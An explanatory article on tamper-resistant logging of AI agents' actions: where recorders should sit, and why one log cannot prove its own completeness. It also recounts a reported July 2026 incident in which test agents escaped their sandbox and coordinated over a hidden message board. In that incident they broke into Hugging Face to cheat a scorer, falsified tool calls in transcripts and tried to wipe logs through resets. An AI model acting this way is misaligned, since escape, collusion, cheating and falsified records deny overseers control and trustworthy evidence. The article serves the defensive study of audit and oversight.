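# Tamper-resistant logs of AI agents' actions: how they survive failure, who should hold them, and when the law requires them

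## What is a tamper-resistant log of an AI agent's actions?

A tamper-resistant log of an AI agent's actions is a running list of records that are hard to alter and that show traces if someone does alter them. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. The log has one record for each event, such as an instruction, a request to a tool, the tool's response or a person's approval. Companies keep logs of agents' actions mostly to find faults and track costs. After a fraud, an accident or a break-in, the log may be the only account of what the agent did, and people who distrust one another then have to rely on it.

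Agents now carry out thousands of tool calls over hours or days. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that agents typically fail by taking a wrong sequence of actions rather than by giving a wrong answer. Nobody can reconstruct such a sequence from its end result alone.

### One payment, record by record

For example, a firm might use an AI agent in its accounts department to pay invoice 2217, for €4,820, from a timber supplier. The agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. Software called the harness passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The company that built the model is the developer, and the firm that runs the agent is the operator. A developer that runs its own agent is both.

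A clerk types an instruction to pay the invoice. The harness writes the first record, which contains the text, the clerk's account, the time and the version of the model. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it names a file-reading tool and gives the location of the invoice. The harness runs the call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, the response to a tool call includes the content and a flag that shows whether the call failed. The harness writes two more records, one for the request and one for the returned text, which includes the supplier's bank account number.

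Next the model requests a call to the payment tool, with the account number and €4,820 as arguments. The firm requires a person to approve any payment above €1,000, so the harness shows the clerk the payment and records the approval. It then sends the request to the payment tool and records that it was sent. When the tool accepts the payment and returns a reference number, the harness records that result. The request and result need separate records because a request without a result leaves it unclear whether the money moved. The last record contains the model's message telling the clerk that the invoice is paid.

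How much goes into each record is a design choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields, which for the payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The call the model proposed: payment tool, €4,820, account number |
| Policy evaluation | The €1,000 rule, its version, and the verdict: ask a person |
| Human approval | The clerk's identity, the text on the clerk's screen, the time |
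| Execution | The request exactly as the harness sent it |
| Effects | "Accepted", with the payment reference |
| Context provenance | A fingerprint of the invoice file; the live system, not a test copy |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent program and the payment tool's code |
| Delegation provenance | Empty here; otherwise, which agent handed over the task and with what authority |

Suppose the supplier complains a week later that no money has arrived. If the account number under "intent" differs from the one under "execution", the harness garbled the request. If those two match but the clerk's screen showed a different number, the clerk approved a different number from the one used. If all three match and the number is still wrong, the error may have come from the invoice file, which a fraudster may have doctored. A similar sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) ties each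 tool call to a session, a plan and the credential that permitted it, so an investigator can find which calls used a given permission after the plan changed.

### Debugging logs and evidence

Most existing agent logs are for debugging, and their default settings reflect that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives software makers common names for the fields in these logs. It recommends recording a tool's name but makes the tool's arguments and result opt-in fields. It also advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, as they are bulky and often sensitive. A log with these settings would show that the payment tool ran at 10:02 without an error, which is enough for an engineer investigating a slow tool. It would be useless to the supplier because it would contain neither the amount nor the account.

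Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that debugging tools are designed for a single party that both writes and reads the records and is allowed to change them. A log meant as evidence has to convince someone with a reason to doubt the operator. That reader also needs to be able to find specific records, such as the safety checks behind an action. In the researchers' tests, which used artificial workloads, structured queries for those checks returned only correct matches, while about 1 in 77 results of a plain text search was correct.

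### Four properties

A log meant as evidence can fail in four separate ways, and a cure for one of them often does nothing for the others.

*Integrity* means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since the harness wrote them. If the firm's maintenance script turns 4,820 into 48,200 while tidying currency fields, the log still has an entry for every event, the file opens normally and the right people hold it, but the figure is wrong.

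*Completeness* means that every relevant event left a record. Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, failed to meet this requirement in 2025. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot could summarise a file for a user without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower gap, in which the audit event was recorded without the file's name. On either account nobody had altered a record, so a check for alteration would have found nothing wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for their own system, because a recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

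*Survivability* means that the records stay readable after the system they describe fails or is destroyed. If the firm keeps its only log on the agent's own machine and a power surge ruins the disk, the records may still be there, complete, unaltered and in the right hands, but unreadable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a constructed case in which a storage migration wipes out one hour of a server's approval records. An auditor then cannot tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao and colleagues call the question "undecidable", since someone may have given an approval that the surviving records don't show.

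The last consideration is *custody*, which means control over where the records are kept and who may read or delete them. The invented firm might hold a faithful, complete and readable log and refuse to show it to the supplier. The custodian is often a vendor. Microsoft generates the audit logs of Copilot use for its customers, and it keeps the logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Custody also mattered in the 2025 case. Pistachio reports that Microsoft fixed the gap in August but had no plans to tell customers that their older logs might be incomplete. This is the finder's account, published on the blog of a company that sells security products, but the OECD also records in an incident entry that Microsoft patched the flaw without notifying customers.

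### Hashes and signatures

Protecting integrity relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a record *r* of any length into 32 bytes, written H(*r*). Changing €4,820 to €4,821 in the record produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash. Anyone who saved H(*r*) can therefore check whether the record has changed by recomputing the hash and comparing the two.

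This works under two conditions. First, the software must encode the same record as the same bytes every time. If it writes 4820 one day and 4820.0 the next, it will produce two different hashes for one payment, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues fix a single encoding before they hash anything. Second, whoever alters the record must not be able to change the noted hash. Otherwise, they can compute a new hash for the false record and replace both.

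The second tool is the digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes a signature *s* from the private key and H(*r*). Anybody can use the public key to check *s* against the record, but nobody can produce a valid *s* for an altered record without the private key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but that person may have stolen the key, and the record may be false.

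Neither tool can reveal that an event went unrecorded. In another constructed case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, a separate system, lists four. Later techniques such as the hash chain, in which each record carries the hash of the one before it, help detect deleted or reordered records, but they can't detect an event the software never logged.

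### Why "tamper-proof" claims too much

A log is tamper-evident if others can detect an alteration, and tamper-resistant if the alteration is also hard to carry out. Suppose a firm emails a hash of each day's log to its outside auditor. A clerk with the right password can still overwrite a record, but the auditor will notice that the hashes no longer match, so the log is tamper-evident. If the firm also sends every record to storage that does not allow overwriting, under an account that neither the clerk nor the agent can use, the log becomes tamper-resistant. Usage is looser in practice, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), for example, puts both kinds of measure under "tamper-resistant logging".

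"Tamper-proof" would mean that nobody can alter the records by any means, and no inspection can establish that. Zhao and colleagues list "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as one of six claims that operators commonly make, and say the tamper-proof half can never be verified. An auditor can check the signatures against known keys, and check the log against a checkpoint held by another party. A checkpoint is a signed statement of how many records the log holds and the hash that summarises them. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that once an attacker fully controls the machine, their system can no longer guarantee that new entries are true. It can only protect the history from before the takeover.

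### Who or what can spoil a log

Some logs already omit an agent's actions by accident, without anyone tampering with them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, and kept a separate record of each run outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent's saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, yet each file looked orderly. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

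An outside attacker may tamper with a log to hide the intrusion. Bindschaedler and colleagues list four ways such an attacker can do this: edit an entry, delete entries, reorder them, or show different versions of the history to different readers.

The agent itself can also overwrite the log if its tools include a command line on the machine that stores it. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old records along with other files, without intending to hide anything, and an attacker could make it do the same by planting an instruction in a document. *Authorization Architectures* reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has named the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

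The operator usually has the widest access to the log and may have the most to lose from what it shows. A firm that paid the wrong account, for example, would benefit if its records showed a careful approval. A developer has a similar motive when the model is at fault. Protection against outsiders does little in these cases because the people under suspicion hold the passwords and signing keys.

### What different readers want from it

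Investigators want nearly complete records so that they can find the cause of an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for all the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers, plus documentation of the system and its tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Copilot that could let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public notices described what happened, but Ezell et al. argue that an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find out why the agent complied.

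Designers disagree about whether to log that last item, the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want it in the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers record it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and property questions, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues also warn that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its output. It therefore seems most useful as a lead for an investigator, and weak as proof of why the agent acted.

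A court needs fewer records but more assurance that they are reliable, because the party that produces the log often has a stake in the outcome. The court needs to know who wrote each record, who could have changed it since, and whether someone neutral can check both. Customers want similar assurance, usually before anything has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to have vendors name the writer of every record, and to find out whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain the records. Regulators want the records to exist and to be available on request. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but as Zhao and colleagues note, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

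These goals conflict. A fuller log may contain more personal data and credentials, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that a complete log is itself a high-value target.

### How far the flight-recorder comparison goes

People often describe such a log as a flight recorder for agents. Both exist to help strangers reconstruct events after a failure, but an aircraft recorder is a separate device in its own armoured case, while an agent's log is often written by the software under investigation. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log (new entries go at the end and old ones stay put) that the running software wrote about itself. Language models made these judgements from the source code. People did not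 check a sample of the judgements for this particular finding, though a model from a second vendor also found no framework that passed. The audit covers the frameworks as published, and an operator may well have added a recorder of its own.

They also tested the effect of having a single writer. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. It left out a reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

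An agent's log also differs from an aircraft recorder in other ways. The recorder has to withstand impact and fire, whereas the worse danger to an agent's log may be an undetected edit by someone with a password. People notice a crash and search for the recorder, but a wrong payment can go unnoticed for months, and by then the records may have expired. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The agent's log has one advantage, which is that software can copy each record to another place within moments of the event.

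For the firm with the timber invoice, the bank statement is the closest thing to an aircraft recorder. The bank wrote it, and neither the agent nor the team that runs the agent can change it. The statement shows that €4,820 left the account and where the money went, but it contains nothing about the invoice, the approval or the model's request.

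## What became of the records in the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The biggest question was whose agents they were, and a record held by someone else, like the bank statement in the invoice example, helped to settle it.

OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a flaw in Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages, and used it from 8 July to reach the internet. They also used Artifactory to leave one another messages. Some agents then found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July agents ran code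 on 41 of the company's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 participating agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing where the agents came from. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it announced this the next day.

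At least six kinds of record survived:

| Record | Who or what produced it | Where it was | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security data | Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face | The first alarm |
| Logs on a code sandbox | The agents, as they worked | A machine outside both companies | The sequence of the attack |
| Monitoring alerts | OpenAI's security tools | OpenAI | Warnings before and after the attack |
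| Transcripts | OpenAI's test system | OpenAI | Each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results |
| Message board | The agents | OpenAI's Artifactory server | What the agents told one another |
| Stored files | The agents | An account with an outside storage company | Credentials that linked the two companies' cases |

Three of the six existed only because the agents left them behind.

### What Hugging Face could recover

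Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. The company gave the log to AI analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this work, which usually takes days, took hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

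Hugging Face made a more modest claim in the longer timeline it published on 27 July. As quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. This leaves open how many other actions there were, though it is not a statement that some logs were lost. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July and add up to 17,613, a total Dubach also calculates in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

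Most of this reconstruction came from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes what is probably the same sandbox, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, allowing anyone on the internet to run code in it. OpenAI reports that its agents gained full control of that customer's sandbox. If it was the same one, they could have deleted or edited the logs, and Hugging Face was lucky to find them. Hugging Face could also draw on its own security data, which had raised the alarm.

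The detail in the logs mattered. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so a log of only successful changes would have left out most of the attack. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that every destructive call the agents made to cloud services included a setting that makes the service simulate the action without carrying it out. Common debugging defaults leave a call's arguments, including this setting, out of the log. A log with those defaults would have shown the same calls without the setting, and a reader might well have taken them for attempted sabotage.

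Hugging Face could not tell from any of this who the attacker was. Its disclosure suggested that the agents ran on either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Most of them actually ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

### How the two companies' records met

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board on Artifactory and instances of disallowed internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. An alert on 5 July led responders to evidence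 that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July with a rebuilt server.

The next alert in OpenAI's account came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents were by then breaking into more systems. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Nobody at the company had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face, although on 17 July the company had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

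Stolen credentials revealed a possible link between the agents and the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had been using somebody's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to hold credentials and attack code. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The shared credentials showed only that the cases might be connected, since two attackers can steal the same ones. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which together made a coincidence unlikely.

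Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone. It came nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, though missing logs had little to do with the delay. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that in early July the leaders responsible did not understand the message board's significance. With hindsight, it also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

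Comparing separate records can also reveal errors in them. Dubach reports that the earliest command Hugging Face recovered that was run with full control of an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first code execution in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30 and the first full control at 11:34. The two accounts may refer to different machines, but if they refer to the same one, OpenAI's confirmed record starts hours late.

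Repairs put some of the evidence at risk. On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also reinstalled compromised machines, which normally overwrites their disks. But it copied the main message board that day and arranged to preserve the files at Organization 1 before removing them. It is less clear what survived the earlier switch to a new server. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, but also told the outside investigators that the switch had erased the messages on the old board. The investigators saw no records of board activity between 26 June and 6 July, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical happened then.

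### What the outside investigators received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack ended.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected in a draft that this left the data incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had touched the main message board, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and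 together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the message board to estimate how much the transcripts had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this sample, they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Most of the transcripts lack a small part of what the agent did.

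Container resets account for some of the gaps. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off software environment. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and could return the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state. Resets came in waves, and the two largest fell late on 10 July and early on 11 July, close to the hour when an agent first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Some agents tried to cause resets to remove incriminating entries. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any succeeded by 13 July, and they are fairly confident that none did because the board shows a long run of failures. They point out, however, that a successful attempt could have erased its own traces.

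The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In the data, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and this remains unexplained.

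The message board is also imperfect evidence. OpenAI estimates that the board holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but cannot rule it out.

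### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain clear signs of falsified tool calls, meaning that the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts.

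All the falsified calls the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, since their automated search missed at least one agent they knew had falsified calls. A more skilful forgery might leave no sign. Wijk and colleagues think they would also have found forgeries of middling quality if agents had managed this, and they found none. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes the agents improved gradually and left their intermediate attempts in the data.

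A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because OpenAI's system recorded what it received and nobody needed to change the record afterwards. The log kept its integrity but was incomplete, since it held a false event in place of the real one. A hash chain also failed to expose the false entries when Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log.

Agents were less successful at changing existing records. Many edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI's system wrote the real transcripts by a different route, so the edits didn't affect what the investigators read. The investigators found no case, at least up to 13 July, in which an agent changed an earlier entry in a real transcript. The recorder's location evidently made a difference. However, OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its infrastructure in the days after 13 July, and the investigators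 had no transcripts of that later break-in.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

The transcripts included the models' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have in July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face infers that the agents expected to find the test's models, datasets and reference solutions on its site, and that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but describe the agents' aim differently. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60 seemed mainly to want to know how the scorer worked, and about 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or other agents' transcripts.

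This only partly supports those who want reasoning in the log, because an AI model sorted the 100 agents by motive and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They also found the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases.

Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to use AI, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read in six days. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also driven about 5% of the agents in the attack, and roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, though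 they noticed no instance of it. Hugging Face, by contrast, ran its analysis on a model that it controlled.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI held the records and set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could ask for more data and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down. The agreement confined them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident.

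OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it withheld the number of container resets and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They took no payment beyond the computing credit.

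The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, write that the broader datasets greatly strengthened the report, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

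OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. They do not report any signed checkpoint from the time of the attack, held by someone other than OpenAI, that they could have used to test that claim.

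## Where must the recorder sit to catch every action?

OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack survived the agents' edits because a separate system wrote them, but some still contained falsified tool calls. A recorder's position affects both who can tamper with it and which events reach it. The harness can record the most about an agent's work. A system that neither the agent nor its operator's team controls can record less, but its records can reveal events missing from the harness's log. A log meant to convince outsiders therefore needs at least two recorders and some way to match their records.

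### Five recording points

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The model's account of its work | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | The model, or anyone who plants text in its input |
| The harness | Model replies, tool requests, results, approvals | Replies it rejects without logging; what a program does once started | The operator, or an agent that can reach the log files |
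| A gateway for tool calls | Requests and responses that pass through it, with arguments | Actions that take another route | Whoever administers the gateway |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | Purpose and approval; effects on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights |
| The receiving system | Requests that arrived, and their effect | Attempts that never arrived; the agent's instructions | The organisation that runs it |

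For invoice 2217, the agent's own report is its final message telling the clerk that the invoice is paid. The model writes this message from the text it has received, so the message can be wrong without any intent to deceive. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that an agent's records of itself are useful for monitoring, but argue that they cannot, on their own, give an outsider proof which the agent's side could not later deny.

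The harness can record the exact arguments and the approval together. However, when the agent runs a program, the harness may log only that the program started. If the agent writes a script that pays ten invoices, the harness's log might contain only the command that ran the script.

A gateway is a server that passes requests from the harness to the tools. It can record the same arguments as the harness, under separate control, but it catches every payment only if the agent has no other way to pay. The firm could arrange this by giving the bank credentials to the gateway alone. If a copy of the credentials is in a file the agent can read, the agent can pay the supplier directly and the gateway will record nothing. OpenAI's agents found a similar side route in the Artifactory server.

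Tools such as auditd and eBPF tracing work at a lower level, logging the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. They can catch what the ten-invoice script does on that machine, regardless of what the harness logged. But *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that they cannot relate these small events to an agent's actions or to a person's approval. They might show that a program opened an encrypted connection to the bank at 10:02, but not the amount paid.

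Zhang's own system, PunkGo, is a separate program to which agents submit each action, though the paper calls it a kernel, the usual name for the core of an operating system. It checks the action against the agent's permissions, can hold it until a person approves, and writes the record. PunkGo is therefore closer to a gateway, and like a gateway it records only what passes through it. When an agent runs a program, part of the record is a hash supplied by the agent's side. PunkGo is fast enough for most agents, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds and about 400 actions per second in Zhang's tests. Its guarantees do not hold against a user with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit the stored records and recompute the hashes.

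The bank, as the receiving system, has the best evidence that money moved. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want every tool and service to record each request as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it. But if the firm's own rules block a payment, the request never reaches the bank, so the bank's records can't show how often the agent tried. If the agent shares an account with the clerks, the bank's records may not identify it either.

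### The fourth email

The email case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows what an auditor can establish from records kept by several writers. Zhao and colleagues invented the case for teaching and did not run an agent. In it, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. Before the agent sends an external email with an attachment, a signed-in person must approve a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attached file. The firm claims that every such email in March 2026 met this policy.

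The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway records the deliveries. For an email on 4 March, the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the file's hash match in all three logs. The auditor can conclude from these records that the email complied.

The agent's log passes every check but lists only three emails with attachments, while the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

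Zhao and colleagues class the fourth email as undecidable. The authorisation server has no grant for it, so it breached the policy if the agent sent it. But the gateway recorded only the account, which doesn't show whether the agent was the sender. They advise the firm to have the gateway record which program sends each message.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

If the gateway's log did not exist, the auditor would have three tidy entries and no reason to look for a fourth. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of reading the agent's log could make up for this. The argument goes as follows:

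1. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, and both have valid grants.
2. In one possible history, the agent sent only *a* and *b*. The firm's claim that every email had a grant is true.
3. In another, the agent also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both.
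5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns a wrong verdict, can only answer "undecidable".

The same construction works for any log without a visible breach, because there is always a possible history with one more action that the agent left out. So no sound rule that uses only the agent's log can confirm that every action complied. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints lodged with an outside party protect the log's integrity but not its completeness. They can't reveal the missing email, because the agent's side computes them from the entries it chose to write, and those entries are the same in both histories.

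A gateway log distinguishes the two histories because it contains *c* in only one of them. That entry shows that someone sent *c*. If it also identifies the agent as the sender, and the authorisation server's log is complete and has no grant for *c*, the auditor can reject the firm's claim from this one email. To confirm the claim, however, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any breach.

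### What the proof assumes

The negative result rests on few assumptions. The main one is that a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads. If every email has to pass through the gateway, that assumption no longer holds and the auditor may be able to confirm the claim, but someone must first establish that nothing can bypass the gateway.

Soundness is also a strict standard, because it allows no errors. Zhao and colleagues leave aside sampling, which financial auditors use routinely. A sample like the one Wijk and colleagues took from the message board can give a useful estimate of how much a log is missing, but it cannot show that every action complied.

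The positive results depend on stronger assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the outside systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter those records. They also assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. That would be false if someone else had signed in with a stolen password.

A further assumption is that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Agents in the July transcripts violated this assumption by falsifying tool calls. The negative result still holds without it, because the two histories in the proof remain possible. But an auditor could no longer treat an entry in the agent's own log as proof that the agent did something wrong.

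### Testing a second record

The proof shows that an outside record is necessary, but not how well one works. Dai and colleagues measured this in the *Hearsay* preprint. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, using models from three vendors and limiting each run to seven minutes. They also kept a two-part ledger outside the harness. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, recorded every request to the model and every reply. A second recorder, on the machine where the agent worked, logged each program that started and each file that changed.

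Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating text found only in the ledger as a sign of omission and text found only in the harness's record as a sign of invention or change. It flagged the omission or fabrication in all 28 falsified logs that had passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. For a harder one, they made a single careful change to each of 115 records and had the software read them one at a time, without the originals. It found 109 of the changes. But it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one after they added more exemptions, some of which they wrote after seeing these records.

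They dealt with that problem by fixing all the rules before the next 84 runs, which used the third vendor's model. The software then found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented text in any unaltered record. It correctly reported missing text in 15 of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Three AI models read an earlier set of 115 altered records, and two of them each detected about half of the changes. The third detected 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered originals. Human readers, who worked in groups of three and decided by majority, detected 37%.

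Both halves of the ledger, the proxy's record and the machine recorder's, mattered. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's record. The proxy also recorded the false result, since that was what the model received. But the recorder on the machine had logged the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

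The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. In another 35 attempts it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 passed. The researchers then changed the rule so that each ledger entry could support only one entry in the record, and the model failed in all 50 attempts in the next round.

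The ledger does not confirm the instructions that the harness sends to the model. It records only the exit code of a run's last tool result, because that result never goes back to the model. As the researchers stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

The tests assumed that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. To see whether anyone could check the operator, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. These matched the ledger byte for byte. Such copies are independent only if the provider and the operator are different companies, and in the July attack OpenAI was both.

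The tests covered short programming tasks, so it is also unclear how well the results carry over to other work. A payment program's exit code might show that it finished normally, but not that the bank moved the money. When an action affects another system, that system's records are still needed.

### What a useful record contains

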